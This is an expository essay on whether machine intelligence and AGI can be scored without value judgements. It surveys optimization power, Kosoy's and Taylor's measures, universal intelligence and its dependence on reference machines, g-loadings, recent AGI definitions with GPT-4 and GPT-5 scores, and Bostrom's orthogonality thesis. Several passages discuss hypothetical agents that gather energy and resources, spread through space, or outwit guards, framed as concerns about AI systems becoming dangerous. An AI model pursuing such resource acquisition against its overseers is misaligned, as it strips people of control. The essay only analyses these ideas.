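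Dividing also requires a common unit for resources. A machine might give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory. Yudkowsky asks whether this means memory is really worth twice as much or the machine just uses its processor badly. Economists usually convert resources using market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuation to whoever sets the prices, and that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". Prices also reflect what buyers want. If people wanted more video games and bid up the price of graphics chips, a machine that used those chips to design bridges would be scored as less intelligent, even though neither the machine nor its bridges had changed.

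Whether something is a resource can even depend on the agent's goals. One commenter on the same post defines a resource as something that could serve several goals, but that an agent can't use for one without giving up another. A box of paperclips is a resource to a machine that would melt them down to make staples, but for a machine whose goal is to have paperclips for their own sake, the box is part of what it is trying to achieve.

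Yudkowsky calls his division "handwaving" and says that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. A mind that does better than another with the same resources is more intelligent, however time and memory are weighted. If one used more memory and the other more time, there may be no way to rank them. Like Blackwell's theorem about forecasters, a partial ordering avoids bringing in anyone's values by leaving many pairs unranked. MIRI's phrase "divided by resources used" implies a number for each system, which requires someone to decide how much memory counts as equal to an hour.

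### Penalising complicated goals

Optimization power takes the agent's preferences as given, but an observer often has to guess them. Suppose a coin lands in a particular sequence of heads and tails over 30 tosses. If some mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has achieved 30 bits of optimization. But naming the sequence also takes 30 bits, so an observer who assumes such a mind gains nothing over one who just writes down the results. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore sets two conditions for assuming that a mind is at work. Describing what the mind wants and how capable it is must take fewer bits than it saves in describing what happens. There must also be no better explanation without a mind, as there is for a coin that always lands heads.

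Kosoy builds a similar penalty into a measure of agency. Leaving out the agent's beliefs, whose complexity also counts against an interpretation, it works roughly like this:

$$g(\pi) \approx \max_U\left[L_\pi(U) - K(U)\right]$$

$U$ is a goal that an observer might attribute to the agent $\pi$, and $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that states it. $L_\pi(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that achieves $U$ at least as well as the agent does. The observer tries every goal and keeps the one with the largest $L_\pi(U) - K(U)$. An agent scores highly if it achieves a simple goal better than any simple program could.

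With invented numbers, the father's games might look like this:

| Goal attributed to the father | Bits to state the goal | Bits in the shortest program that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| To lose | 200 | 210 | 10 |
| To lose narrowly without her noticing | 600 | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

A very short program can lose by resigning, so the father gets almost no credit for merely losing. The made-up goal in the last row fits him perfectly but takes as long to state as his behaviour does to describe. His score of 4,400 comes from the goal of losing narrowly. The television watcher scores close to 0 because a short program can turn on a television and stay put. The measure therefore treats trivial and invented goals the same way.

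It also makes the evaluator's choice of programming language less important. Kosoy notes that switching languages changes any agent's score by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the two languages but not on the agent. Legg and Hutter's measure has no comparable guarantee. The fixed amount could still be large enough to matter when comparing two ordinary agents.

The measure isn't neutral between goals, though, because simple goals take fewer bits to describe. The father loses only so that his daughter will go on enjoying chess, and defining enjoyment might take 50,000 bits. In that case the formula would wrongly give his goal as losing narrowly. Another father who played in exactly the same way, but lost narrowly for its own sake, would get the same score and the same goal. Their behaviour would differ only if the first father found out that his daughter enjoyed something else more.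 Favouring simple explanations isn't the same as favouring simple goals, but the formula can still misdescribe agents whose goals are as complicated as people's usually are.

Kosoy hopes to show that a highly capable agent's goals are nearly unique, so that an observer could recover them from its behaviour. The original conjecture was false, though Kosoy thinks other versions might be true. For a stone, there is probably no set of goals that fits its behaviour best.

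The measure also ignores how long a program takes to run. In principle, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, even though no real computer could finish the search. Since $g$ can't be much larger than the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way, this perfect player gets a low score, and a merely good player with more complicated behavior could get a higher one. Kosoy says the measure will need to account for limited computing resources, which means deciding again how heavily to penalize the use of each resource.

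### The paperclip maker and the staple maker

In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to avoid identifying an agent's final goals. She imagines two very capable machines, one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and one that aims to make as many staples as possible. It would be silly to call the paperclip machine unintelligent because it makes few staples. Early on, the two would act much the same, gathering energy, perhaps from the nuclear reactions in stars, and spreading through space to find more. They would differ only later, when one filled the universe with paperclips and the other filled it with staples.

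Aims such as gathering energy are convergent instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any final goal. Taylor's rough, provisional definition is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, "tends to" means across many possible environments, so bad luck in one matters little.

Taylor would first measure intelligence and then ask how equally intelligent agents differ, whereas the usual approach is to ask what an agent wants and then how well it gets it. The two machines would turn out to differ in something like their goals. She thinks it is better not to assume a list of final goals at the start, because an animal's brain might contain nothing so tidy.

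She illustrates the problem with a world of three states called "start", "left" and "right". From "start", an agent can go left or right, and then it stays where it is forever. The agent assigns a value $V$ to each state and always moves to the state with the highest expected value. Its values are consistent if

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $t(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The equation puts no limit on the values of "left" and "right", because each leads only to itself. But the value of "start" must equal the larger of those two values. If "left" is worth 3 and "right" is worth 5, "start" must be worth 5.

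An engineer who wants to give this agent different goals can therefore change "left" to 8, as long as she also changes "start" to 8. The agent will then go left as competently as it used to go right. If she changes only "start", she can make the agent worse at getting what it wants. Suppose the agent first has to choose between "start" and a café, where it would stay forever and which it values at 6. With "start" at its correct value of 5, it chooses the café. If the engineer raises "start" to 7, the agent chooses "start" over the café and ends at "right", which is worth only 5 to it. Nowhere it can stay is worth 7 to it, so the change hasn't given it a new goal.

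Taylor argues that some changes to an agent affect only its goals while others damage its intelligence, and that it may be hard to tell which is which. In another of her examples, an agent has a fixed habit of digging a ditch and filling it in again. An observer could say that the agent loves ditches, but the habit would leave it less energy for everything else, so its score would fall.

### Goals that lower the score

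If an agent's final goal doesn't call for many resources, it scores badly on Taylor's measure however skilfully it pursues that goal. One case she discusses is an impatient agent. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips today, or invest its steel and make 1,000 in ten years. If it hardly cares about anything beyond this week, making 100 today is the right choice by its own standards. But it will gather fewer resources over the years than a patient machine, so it counts as less intelligent. Too much patience could also lower the score, for example if an agent spent most of its resources on unlikely ways to prevent the heat death of the universe.

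Her most extreme case is an agent that wants to die as soon as possible. It would fail to gather energy or anything else that lasts. If guards were determined to keep such an agent running and it outwitted them all within an hour, it would get credit under Sternberg's and Russell's definitions, but little under Taylor's. The father would also get little under Taylor's, since losing to his daughter brings him neither energy nor influence.

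Some goals could raise the score instead. Taylor imagines agents that wrongly believe in Newtonian physics and like arrangements of matter that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers. They would acquire a powerful tool just by making what they like. This makes the measure's partiality clearer, because two agents could reason equally well and one could still gather more only because of what it likes.

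Taylor's measure treats a world where the agent holds more resources as a better result than one where it holds fewer. Using this standard doesn't require anyone to approve of paperclips or energy, and many agents would agree with it as far as it serves their goals. But the agent that wants to die is being judged by someone else's standard. The measure is therefore closer to neutral among ambitious, patient agents than among all agents.

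It also assumes that instrumental goals converge. A commenter on Taylor's proposal argued that they converge only for highly capable agents, which control so much that what they control overlaps. A bee and a beaver need different things, and neither could make much use of a nuclear reactor. A weak system's score could therefore depend more on which resources the measure counts than on how well the system pursues them.

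### Answering one question, and inheriting a fortune

Another commenter objected that gathering resources helps only a system that can use them later. A system that answers one mathematics question and then stops cannot do this, but it might still answer intelligently. So the commenter thought that pursuing instrumental goals was a measure of intelligence in some settings, not a definition of it. Taylor replied that she was mainly interested in AI systems that could become important or dangerous by pursuing these goals, and that inventing new technology takes many steps. For single questions, an evaluator could measure accuracy instead. But she pointed out that a system that gave wrong answers on purpose would then be rated unintelligent, which is the problem she was trying to avoid.

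Her reply gives a good reason to measure how well systems gather resources, but it also limits the definition. Someone worried about AI systems taking control would want this measurement even if gathering resources had nothing to do with intelligence. The evaluator focuses on those systems because of the evaluator's own concerns.

Patel objects that goal-based definitions confuse intelligence with power. He wasn't writing about Taylor, but the objection applies especially strongly to Taylor's measure, because money and influence are convergent instrumental goals and a ruler has plenty of both. Patel points out that physicists don't run the world, and that AI companies improve their systems by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, where skill isn't strongly correlated with power. A system could therefore become far better at mathematics while its score on Taylor's measure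 barely changed.

Russell distinguishes intelligence from power, which he defines as the ability to achieve your objectives regardless of what others want or do. A rich heir can achieve a great deal despite foolish decisions, because his wealth covers the losses. A prisoner may choose every action perfectly and still not get out. Under Russell's definition, intelligence depends on whether an agent's actions were right given its situation, so the prisoner scores higher than the heir.

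Taylor's idea of using many environments helps with this if the evaluator gives every agent the same start in each one. The heir would then begin without his fortune. If one agent ends up with more energy, money and knowledge than another, it scores higher whatever weight the evaluator gives each. But if it ends up with twice the energy and half the knowledge, the evaluator needs an exchange rate between them, just as Yudkowsky needed one for memory and time.

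Another suggestion in the same discussion was to measure how wide a range of goals an agent could reach if it adopted them. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maker could ever steer towards a world with few paperclips. She said that perhaps the whole machine couldn't, but if its goals formed a separate module, the rest of it might be able to. An engineer could then replace the paperclip goal with one of making staples or curing malaria, and see how well the machine did each time. The engineer would no longer need to know the machine's original goal, but would have to decide which goals to put in.

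## Choosing and weighting the tasks

An engineer who could change a machine's goals would still have to decide which goals to test and how much each result should count. Suppose she tests two systems on three types of tasks and scores each system out of 100 on each type.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Household repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| System B | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If all three families count equally, both systems average 60. If mathematics has a weight of 0.5, writing 0.3 and repairs 0.2, A beats B by 69 to 57. Changing only the weights, to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, puts B ahead by 63 to 51.

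A's lead over B is 40 times the difference between the weight of mathematics and the weight of repairs. So A ranks higher whenever mathematics has more weight than repairs, and the weight of writing affects only the size of the lead.

Weighting the tasks equally doesn't avoid the decision, because the engineer could divide them up differently. If she splits repairs into plumbing and carpentry, and each system does as well at both as it did at repairs overall, B wins 62.5 to 52.5.

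The ranking wouldn't depend on her opinions if something else could supply the weights. Researchers have looked for them in mathematics and in statistics.

### No free lunch

The simplest mathematical rule is to count every possible environment equally, but then every agent gets the same score. Suppose a light is either red or green each day, and an agent has to guess the next day's colour for three days. There are eight possible sequences of colours. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the remaining sequences continue with red and half with green. So if all eight count equally, an agent that looks for patterns averages one and a half right guesses out of three, the same as an agent that tosses a coin or one that always says "red".

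David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no method of searching for the best solution to a problem does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This is known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. A light that is always red has a much shorter program than most irregular sequences, so it gets far more weight, and an agent that expects patterns to continue does better than one that guesses at random. They allow that a more general theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

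This reply is correct, but it means that the agents' scores differ only because the measure gives some environments more weight than others. With equal weights, the agents would tie. Someone who wants to use the score therefore needs a reason to accept those weights.

### Weights from a programming language

Because each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, an agent's universal intelligence depends almost entirely on environments whose programs are at most about 100 bits long. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need longer programs. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, which is too few to describe a hospital ward or a lawsuit in a normal programming language, so an agent's skill at nursing or law would hardly affect its score.

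The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Veness say there is no canonical one. If the machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments made of lists have short programs and count for more. A machine like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, gives more weight to environments with that structure. A very simple machine gives more weight to small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests.

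Legg and Veness also considered a complex machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. They thought this was the best kind of complex machine because they wanted agents to be effective at real problems. For their own test they chose a tiny language with eight symbols, partly because random programs are easy to generate in it.

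These two reasons involve values to different degrees. Wanting agents to be good at real problems is a value, and choosing a machine for that reason builds the value into the score. Choosing one for convenience doesn't express a view about which tasks matter, but it also gives no reason to care more about the tasks that happen to have short programs in a language with eight symbols.

Switching machines adds only a limited number of errors for a predictor that relies on Occam's razor, because the switch changes the length of any shortest program by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Universal intelligence has no such protection, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad the results can be.

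In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets the maximum reward forever if its first action is to take the left door, and nothing forever if it takes the right door. They construct weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total and share the other 0.1% among all environments in their original proportions. They use a version of the measure with discounted rewards, so scores lie between 0 and 1. Every agent that starts with the left door then scores above 0.999, even if it never does anything else, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is.

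This only requires the programs of all other environments to become about ten bits longer.

Leike and Hutter can use this method against any agent. AIXI has the highest score on a given machine, but they can look up its first action and build a new machine that puts the empty room behind that door. On the new machine, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

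Another construction keeps the test the same but changes the machine that AIXI uses to form its expectations. The new machine makes AIXI assign a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the routine predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, so will AIXI, which is worse than random guessing.

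Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-invented the measure. They mean that the score depends on the choice of machine, which need not reflect anyone's values.

The obvious response is to allow only natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. In 2010, Markus Müller imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with a shorter translation program making a move more likely. He hoped that the long-run share of time spent on each machine would show how natural it was, but no stable set of shares exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard machine.

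In practice the problem may be less severe. Legg and Veness expected that with a fairly natural machine and ordinary learning programs, the choice would affect a test's results without making the test useless. Their hope is reasonable, but it applies to machines that somebody has already accepted as fairly natural. The mathematics replaces a choice of weights with a choice of programming language, which is easier to state precisely but no easier to justify.

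### Weights from correlations between tests

Psychologists have a statistical way to weight tests. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and in the early twentieth century Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden factor, which he called *g*, accounts for this. A test's loading is its correlation with the hidden factor. If one factor explains all the correlations between three tests, the loading of test 1 is

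$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. Psychologists can give more weight to tests with higher loadings, without asking anyone which tests are important.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses a proposal by the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham to study *g* because cultures disagree about what intelligence includes. Warne and Burningham regard the boundaries of *g* as a matter of "statistical observation".

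However, *g* depends on which tests are in the battery. Suppose a psychologist gives people tests of vocabulary, reading and number series. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.72, and each correlates with number series at 0.4. By the formula, vocabulary and reading each have a loading of 0.85, and number series has a loading of 0.47.

Now she replaces the reading test with arithmetic, which correlates at 0.72 with number series and 0.4 with vocabulary. The loading of vocabulary drops to 0.47 and that of number series rises to 0.85. People's answers on the vocabulary and number series tests haven't changed, and the two tests still correlate at 0.4, but the hidden factor used to be mostly about words and is now mostly about numbers.

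A larger and more varied battery would reduce this effect, but someone would have to judge what counts as varied. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote the intelligence researcher Ian Deary, who says psychologists have long worried about whether *g* differs from one battery to another. Researchers also disagree about how many narrower abilities there are and what to call them.

Loadings also depend on how much people differ in their performance on a task, not on how much the task matters to them. If everyone in a sample can recognise their own mother's face, scores on a test of this ability don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores or contribute to *g*. Yet most people would rather lose some vocabulary than this ability.

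Even a perfect set of tests for people might not suit machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could consist of separate programs for continuing number series, finding patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. In people, a high score on these puzzles is evidence of other abilities because the abilities tend to occur together. Correlations between people don't show whether those abilities also occur together in a machine.

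### The argument from thick concepts

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that the choice of which tasks count inevitably depends on values. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they start from the idea that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and evaluates it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence.

A researcher defining intelligence has to decide whether it includes abilities such as remembering faces, haggling or calming a crying baby. She could know everything about how people do these things and still not know which to include. According to Anderson, people count an ability as intelligence partly because they value it. This would explain why definitions vary between cultures and why experts within one culture disagree.

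A researcher who drops the ordinary word and studies a technical quantity like *g* still has to say why *g* is worth measuring. Psychologists often answer that IQ scores predict people's health, education and careers, which are important because people value them. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, so their choice of tasks depended on what schools wanted pupils to learn.

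The same argument applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. SuperGLUE averages the results of eight language tasks and is meant to measure progress towards general language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark for language models, includes a task on detecting toxic language, and its designers say they selected tasks for their social importance.

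Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make a good case that these choices have consequences people care about. Popular benchmarks attract money and researchers to the kinds of model that do well on them. Other kinds then get less attention, do worse on later tests, and look less promising than they may actually be.

A choice can have important consequences without expressing a view about what is important. If a council draws lots to decide which street to repair first, the result matters to the residents but doesn't mean that the council values one street more than another. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite an argument by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues that the designers of benchmarks like SuperGLUE seem to have chosen tasks mainly for convenience. If so, the benchmarks' scores are more arbitrary than value-laden.

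The argument is stronger for tests that people have a reason to use. A test whose tasks were drawn at random from all possible tasks would be value-free, but it would consist almost entirely of things nobody has ever wanted done. Once the designer removes the tasks that seem pointless, the test depends on her judgment of which tasks are worth doing.

### What three definitions of AGI count

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the most explicit of the three definitions about its standard. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that it treats other kinds of work as less valuable. If "economically valuable" means paid, a parent who looks after her own child is not doing economically valuable work, but she and her neighbour both would be if they paid each other to look after each other's children.

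"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a town has six cleaners earning $20,000 each and four engineers earning $100,000 each. A machine that outperforms only the engineers would cover 40% of the jobs and 77% of the wages. A machine that outperforms only the cleaners would cover 60% of the jobs and 23% of the wages. Counting jobs treats every worker equally, while counting wages gives more weight to what people with money want to buy.

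An older proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor guide to generality, since a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has the more neutral-sounding aim of providing a common language for comparing AI systems. Its levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, rise from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The paper also rates how general a system is. Morris and colleagues reject economic value as the only standard and want to include tasks that people value for other reasons, even if they are hard to measure.

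They leave out physical tasks, however, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize them for not explaining why. Physical tasks aren't obviously harder to specify. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once suggested testing a machine by sending it into an ordinary American home to make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. Some evaluators may be making that judgement, but others might leave out physical tasks because they want to study reasoning, just as someone who studies hearing can ignore eyesight without thinking it less important.

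Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer the most detailed of the three definitions. They call a system AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of research on correlations between tests. They then adapt tests for people to AI systems and give each of ten domains a weight of 10%. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

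| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

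As with plumbing and carpentry, the effect of equal weights depends on how the designers divide up the domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If they were one domain, scored as their average, GPT-5 would score 65% instead of 57%. Weights within a domain also depend on how it is divided. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is one of ten abilities under speed and contributes 1% of the total, while knowledge of history contributes 2%.

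The standard of a well-educated adult also depends on where that adult was educated. The sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna and the president of the United States. An educated person in Jakarta might know less about these and more about the Majapahit empire. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and aren't culturally neutral. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* raises the more basic objection that ignorance isn't a lack of intelligence. We don't think a competent adult is unintelligent just because she can't answer questions about a subject she has never come across.

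### Bodies and averages

Designers who use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory still have to choose which of its abilities to include, even though psychologists developed the theory before anyone wanted to score GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, and that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

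*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but weights abilities very differently. It bases half of a system's generality score on the average of its cognitive abilities and half on sensing and movement, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. A system without a body could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but only 50% on this one.

These choices would determine whether system A or system B scores higher, even if the evaluators cited the same psychological theory. If household repairs don't count because they are physical, A wins by 75 to 55. If repairs make up half the score, with mathematics and writing sharing the other half, B wins by 62.5 to 52.5.

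Even after choosing the weights, an evaluator has to choose a kind of average. With an ordinary average, strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages in which weaknesses can count for more:

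$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the system's score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. If $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the weakest domains have more influence. The formula doesn't work when $p$ is exactly 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root. When $p$ is −1, the result is called the harmonic mean. He applies these rules to the published domain scores:

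| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

His total for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the original. The combined score is the average result as $p$ goes from −1 to 1.

GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean exactly 0. Fourati prevents this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times larger, but still tiny, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 25%. So this result depends heavily on a technical setting that has nothing to do with what the system can do.

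Fourati supports his combined score of 24% by pointing to ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of ARC-AGI-3, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. He thinks these results fit 24% better than 58%. This is weak evidence, because his score and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and ARC-AGI-2 is itself a particular choice of tasks.

His main argument is that abilities depend on each other. A system that can't remember anything from last week will struggle to run a month-long project, however well it reasons. How badly poor memory affects a given job is a question of fact, but the choice of which jobs to consider is not. A tourist who wants a menu translated may not mind if the translator forgets her immediately. The geometric mean with equal weights breaks the tie between systems A and B in favour of B, by 59.4 to 54.5, because B has no very weak area.

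Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say their weights are one of many possible configurations, and that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting a system's full profile as well as its total score.

### A scale for every mind

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who criticised the idea that AI will progress in a line from narrow systems through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. She describes current chatbots as "savant systems", which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

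Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they think there are far too many kinds of goal and environment for any one list or weighting to be correct. If someone divides all cognitive tasks into types, weights them and finds that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another way to divide and weight the tasks that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

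Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People can achieve their goals in only a few environments, and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or inside a star. They can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test made of tasks that people find natural will make people look general and other minds look narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it.

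The choice of weights matters less if a system that is better at one task is nearly always better at the others, because most reasonable weightings will then rank systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people's intellectual skills are only weakly related. Fourati cites the opposite finding, that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. If Fourati's sources are right, a single scale may work better for people than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

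The evidence about machines is also mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many capabilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. This suggests that a common factor could rank those systems fairly well. But GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so a common factor for language models might be of little use for comparing them with people.

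Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some comparisons hold by almost any plausible standard, such as that a chess program is narrower than a person. Similarly, if a third system scored 95, 70 and 75 on the engineer's three families of tasks, it would beat both A and B whatever weights she chose. But comparisons that hold under every weighting give only a partial ordering, as in Blackwell's theorem, and they leave A and B unranked.

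### Judging how much and judging how good

Defenders of neutral measurement can accept that people choose tasks for their own reasons and still deny that the resulting scores are value judgements. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished characterising judgements, which estimate how far something has a certain property, from appraising judgements, which express approval or disapproval. A vet who says that a dog is anaemic is comparing its red blood cells with a normal level. She probably also thinks anaemia is bad for dogs, but that is a separate judgement, and someone who didn't care about dogs' health could still accept her diagnosis.

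Thick concepts combine description and evaluation in one word, but speakers can often separate the two, as when a detective calls a burglar intelligent without approving of the burglary.

Critics can rightly reply that values helped to shape the concept of anaemia. Doctors chose a threshold for red blood cells because lower levels tend to cause harm. But their choice doesn't change the number of cells in the dog's blood. Likewise, once the tasks and weights are fixed, anyone can check A's score of 69, whether or not they care about mathematics.

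The comparison with anaemia is less helpful to someone who still has to define AGI. Vets can make characterising judgements about anaemia because they largely agree on what it is, whereas people defining AGI disagree about whether it includes making coffee, knowing history or remembering last week. Nagel's distinction shows that we can judge neutrally how much of a property something has, but it doesn't determine which property to measure.

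One way round this is to claim less for the score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "deflationary" approach, which treats *g* as only a shorthand for the correlations between certain tests and "AGI" as only a label for passing certain others. Researchers can use such labels to compare systems without claiming to have found what intelligence is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that "Levels of AGI" starts out this way but then brings in views about which tasks are worth including. That seems right, but an inconsistency in one paper doesn't show that people who disagree about whether a label's tasks matter can't use the label neutrally.

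The engineer could also publish her whole table, along with the fact that A ranks above B whenever mathematics counts for more than repairs. People could accept this whatever their values, and each could use it to work out which system to prefer. But the experts in the Microsoft agreement couldn't decide from it alone whether either system is AGI. For a yes or no answer, either the contract has to specify the tasks and weights or the experts have to choose them.

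## Checking whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Some of the experts who settled the test's tasks and weights may instead expect a machine capable enough to pass it to want sensible things. If high skill always came with certain goals, a test of skill would also be a test of goals, even if its designers didn't intend that.

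By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could be superb at all of this and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks a machine with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human values.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" also qualify the claim, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

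### Beliefs, desires and future Tuesdays

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. A more intelligent agent will usually have more accurate beliefs, but if Hume was right, those beliefs alone won't give it a new final goal.

Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that cruelty is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, an agent could still have a stronger desire. It could also be an excellent planner without ever acquiring the belief, or work so differently from us that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires. According to *bostrom on superintelligence 1*, a convinced moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts whatever anyone believes, would probably reject the reply about stronger desires,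 because on this view moral beliefs are the most likely to outweigh other desires. The paper treats the reply about never acquiring the belief as harder to defeat.

Bostrom also borrows an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about all his pleasures and pains except those that will happen on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. If he needed a tooth out and could have it done on Monday with an anaesthetic or on Tuesday without one, he would book Tuesday. He would foresee wanting to cancel when the day came, so he would pay a friend to take him to the dentist whatever he said.

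Parfit thought this man's preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. That claim seems right, since the man has predicted his own change of mind and planned around it very well. But it holds only if we judge the plan by what he wanted when he made it. If we judge it by the total pain in his life, or by what he wants on Tuesday in the dentist's chair, the plan is terrible. The example shows that a skilled planner can have a bizarre goal, and that an evaluator may have to choose between the goals one person has on different days.

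### Building a capable agent for each goal

In *General purpose intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't impossibly complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He tries to show that such agents could exist by describing how to make them.

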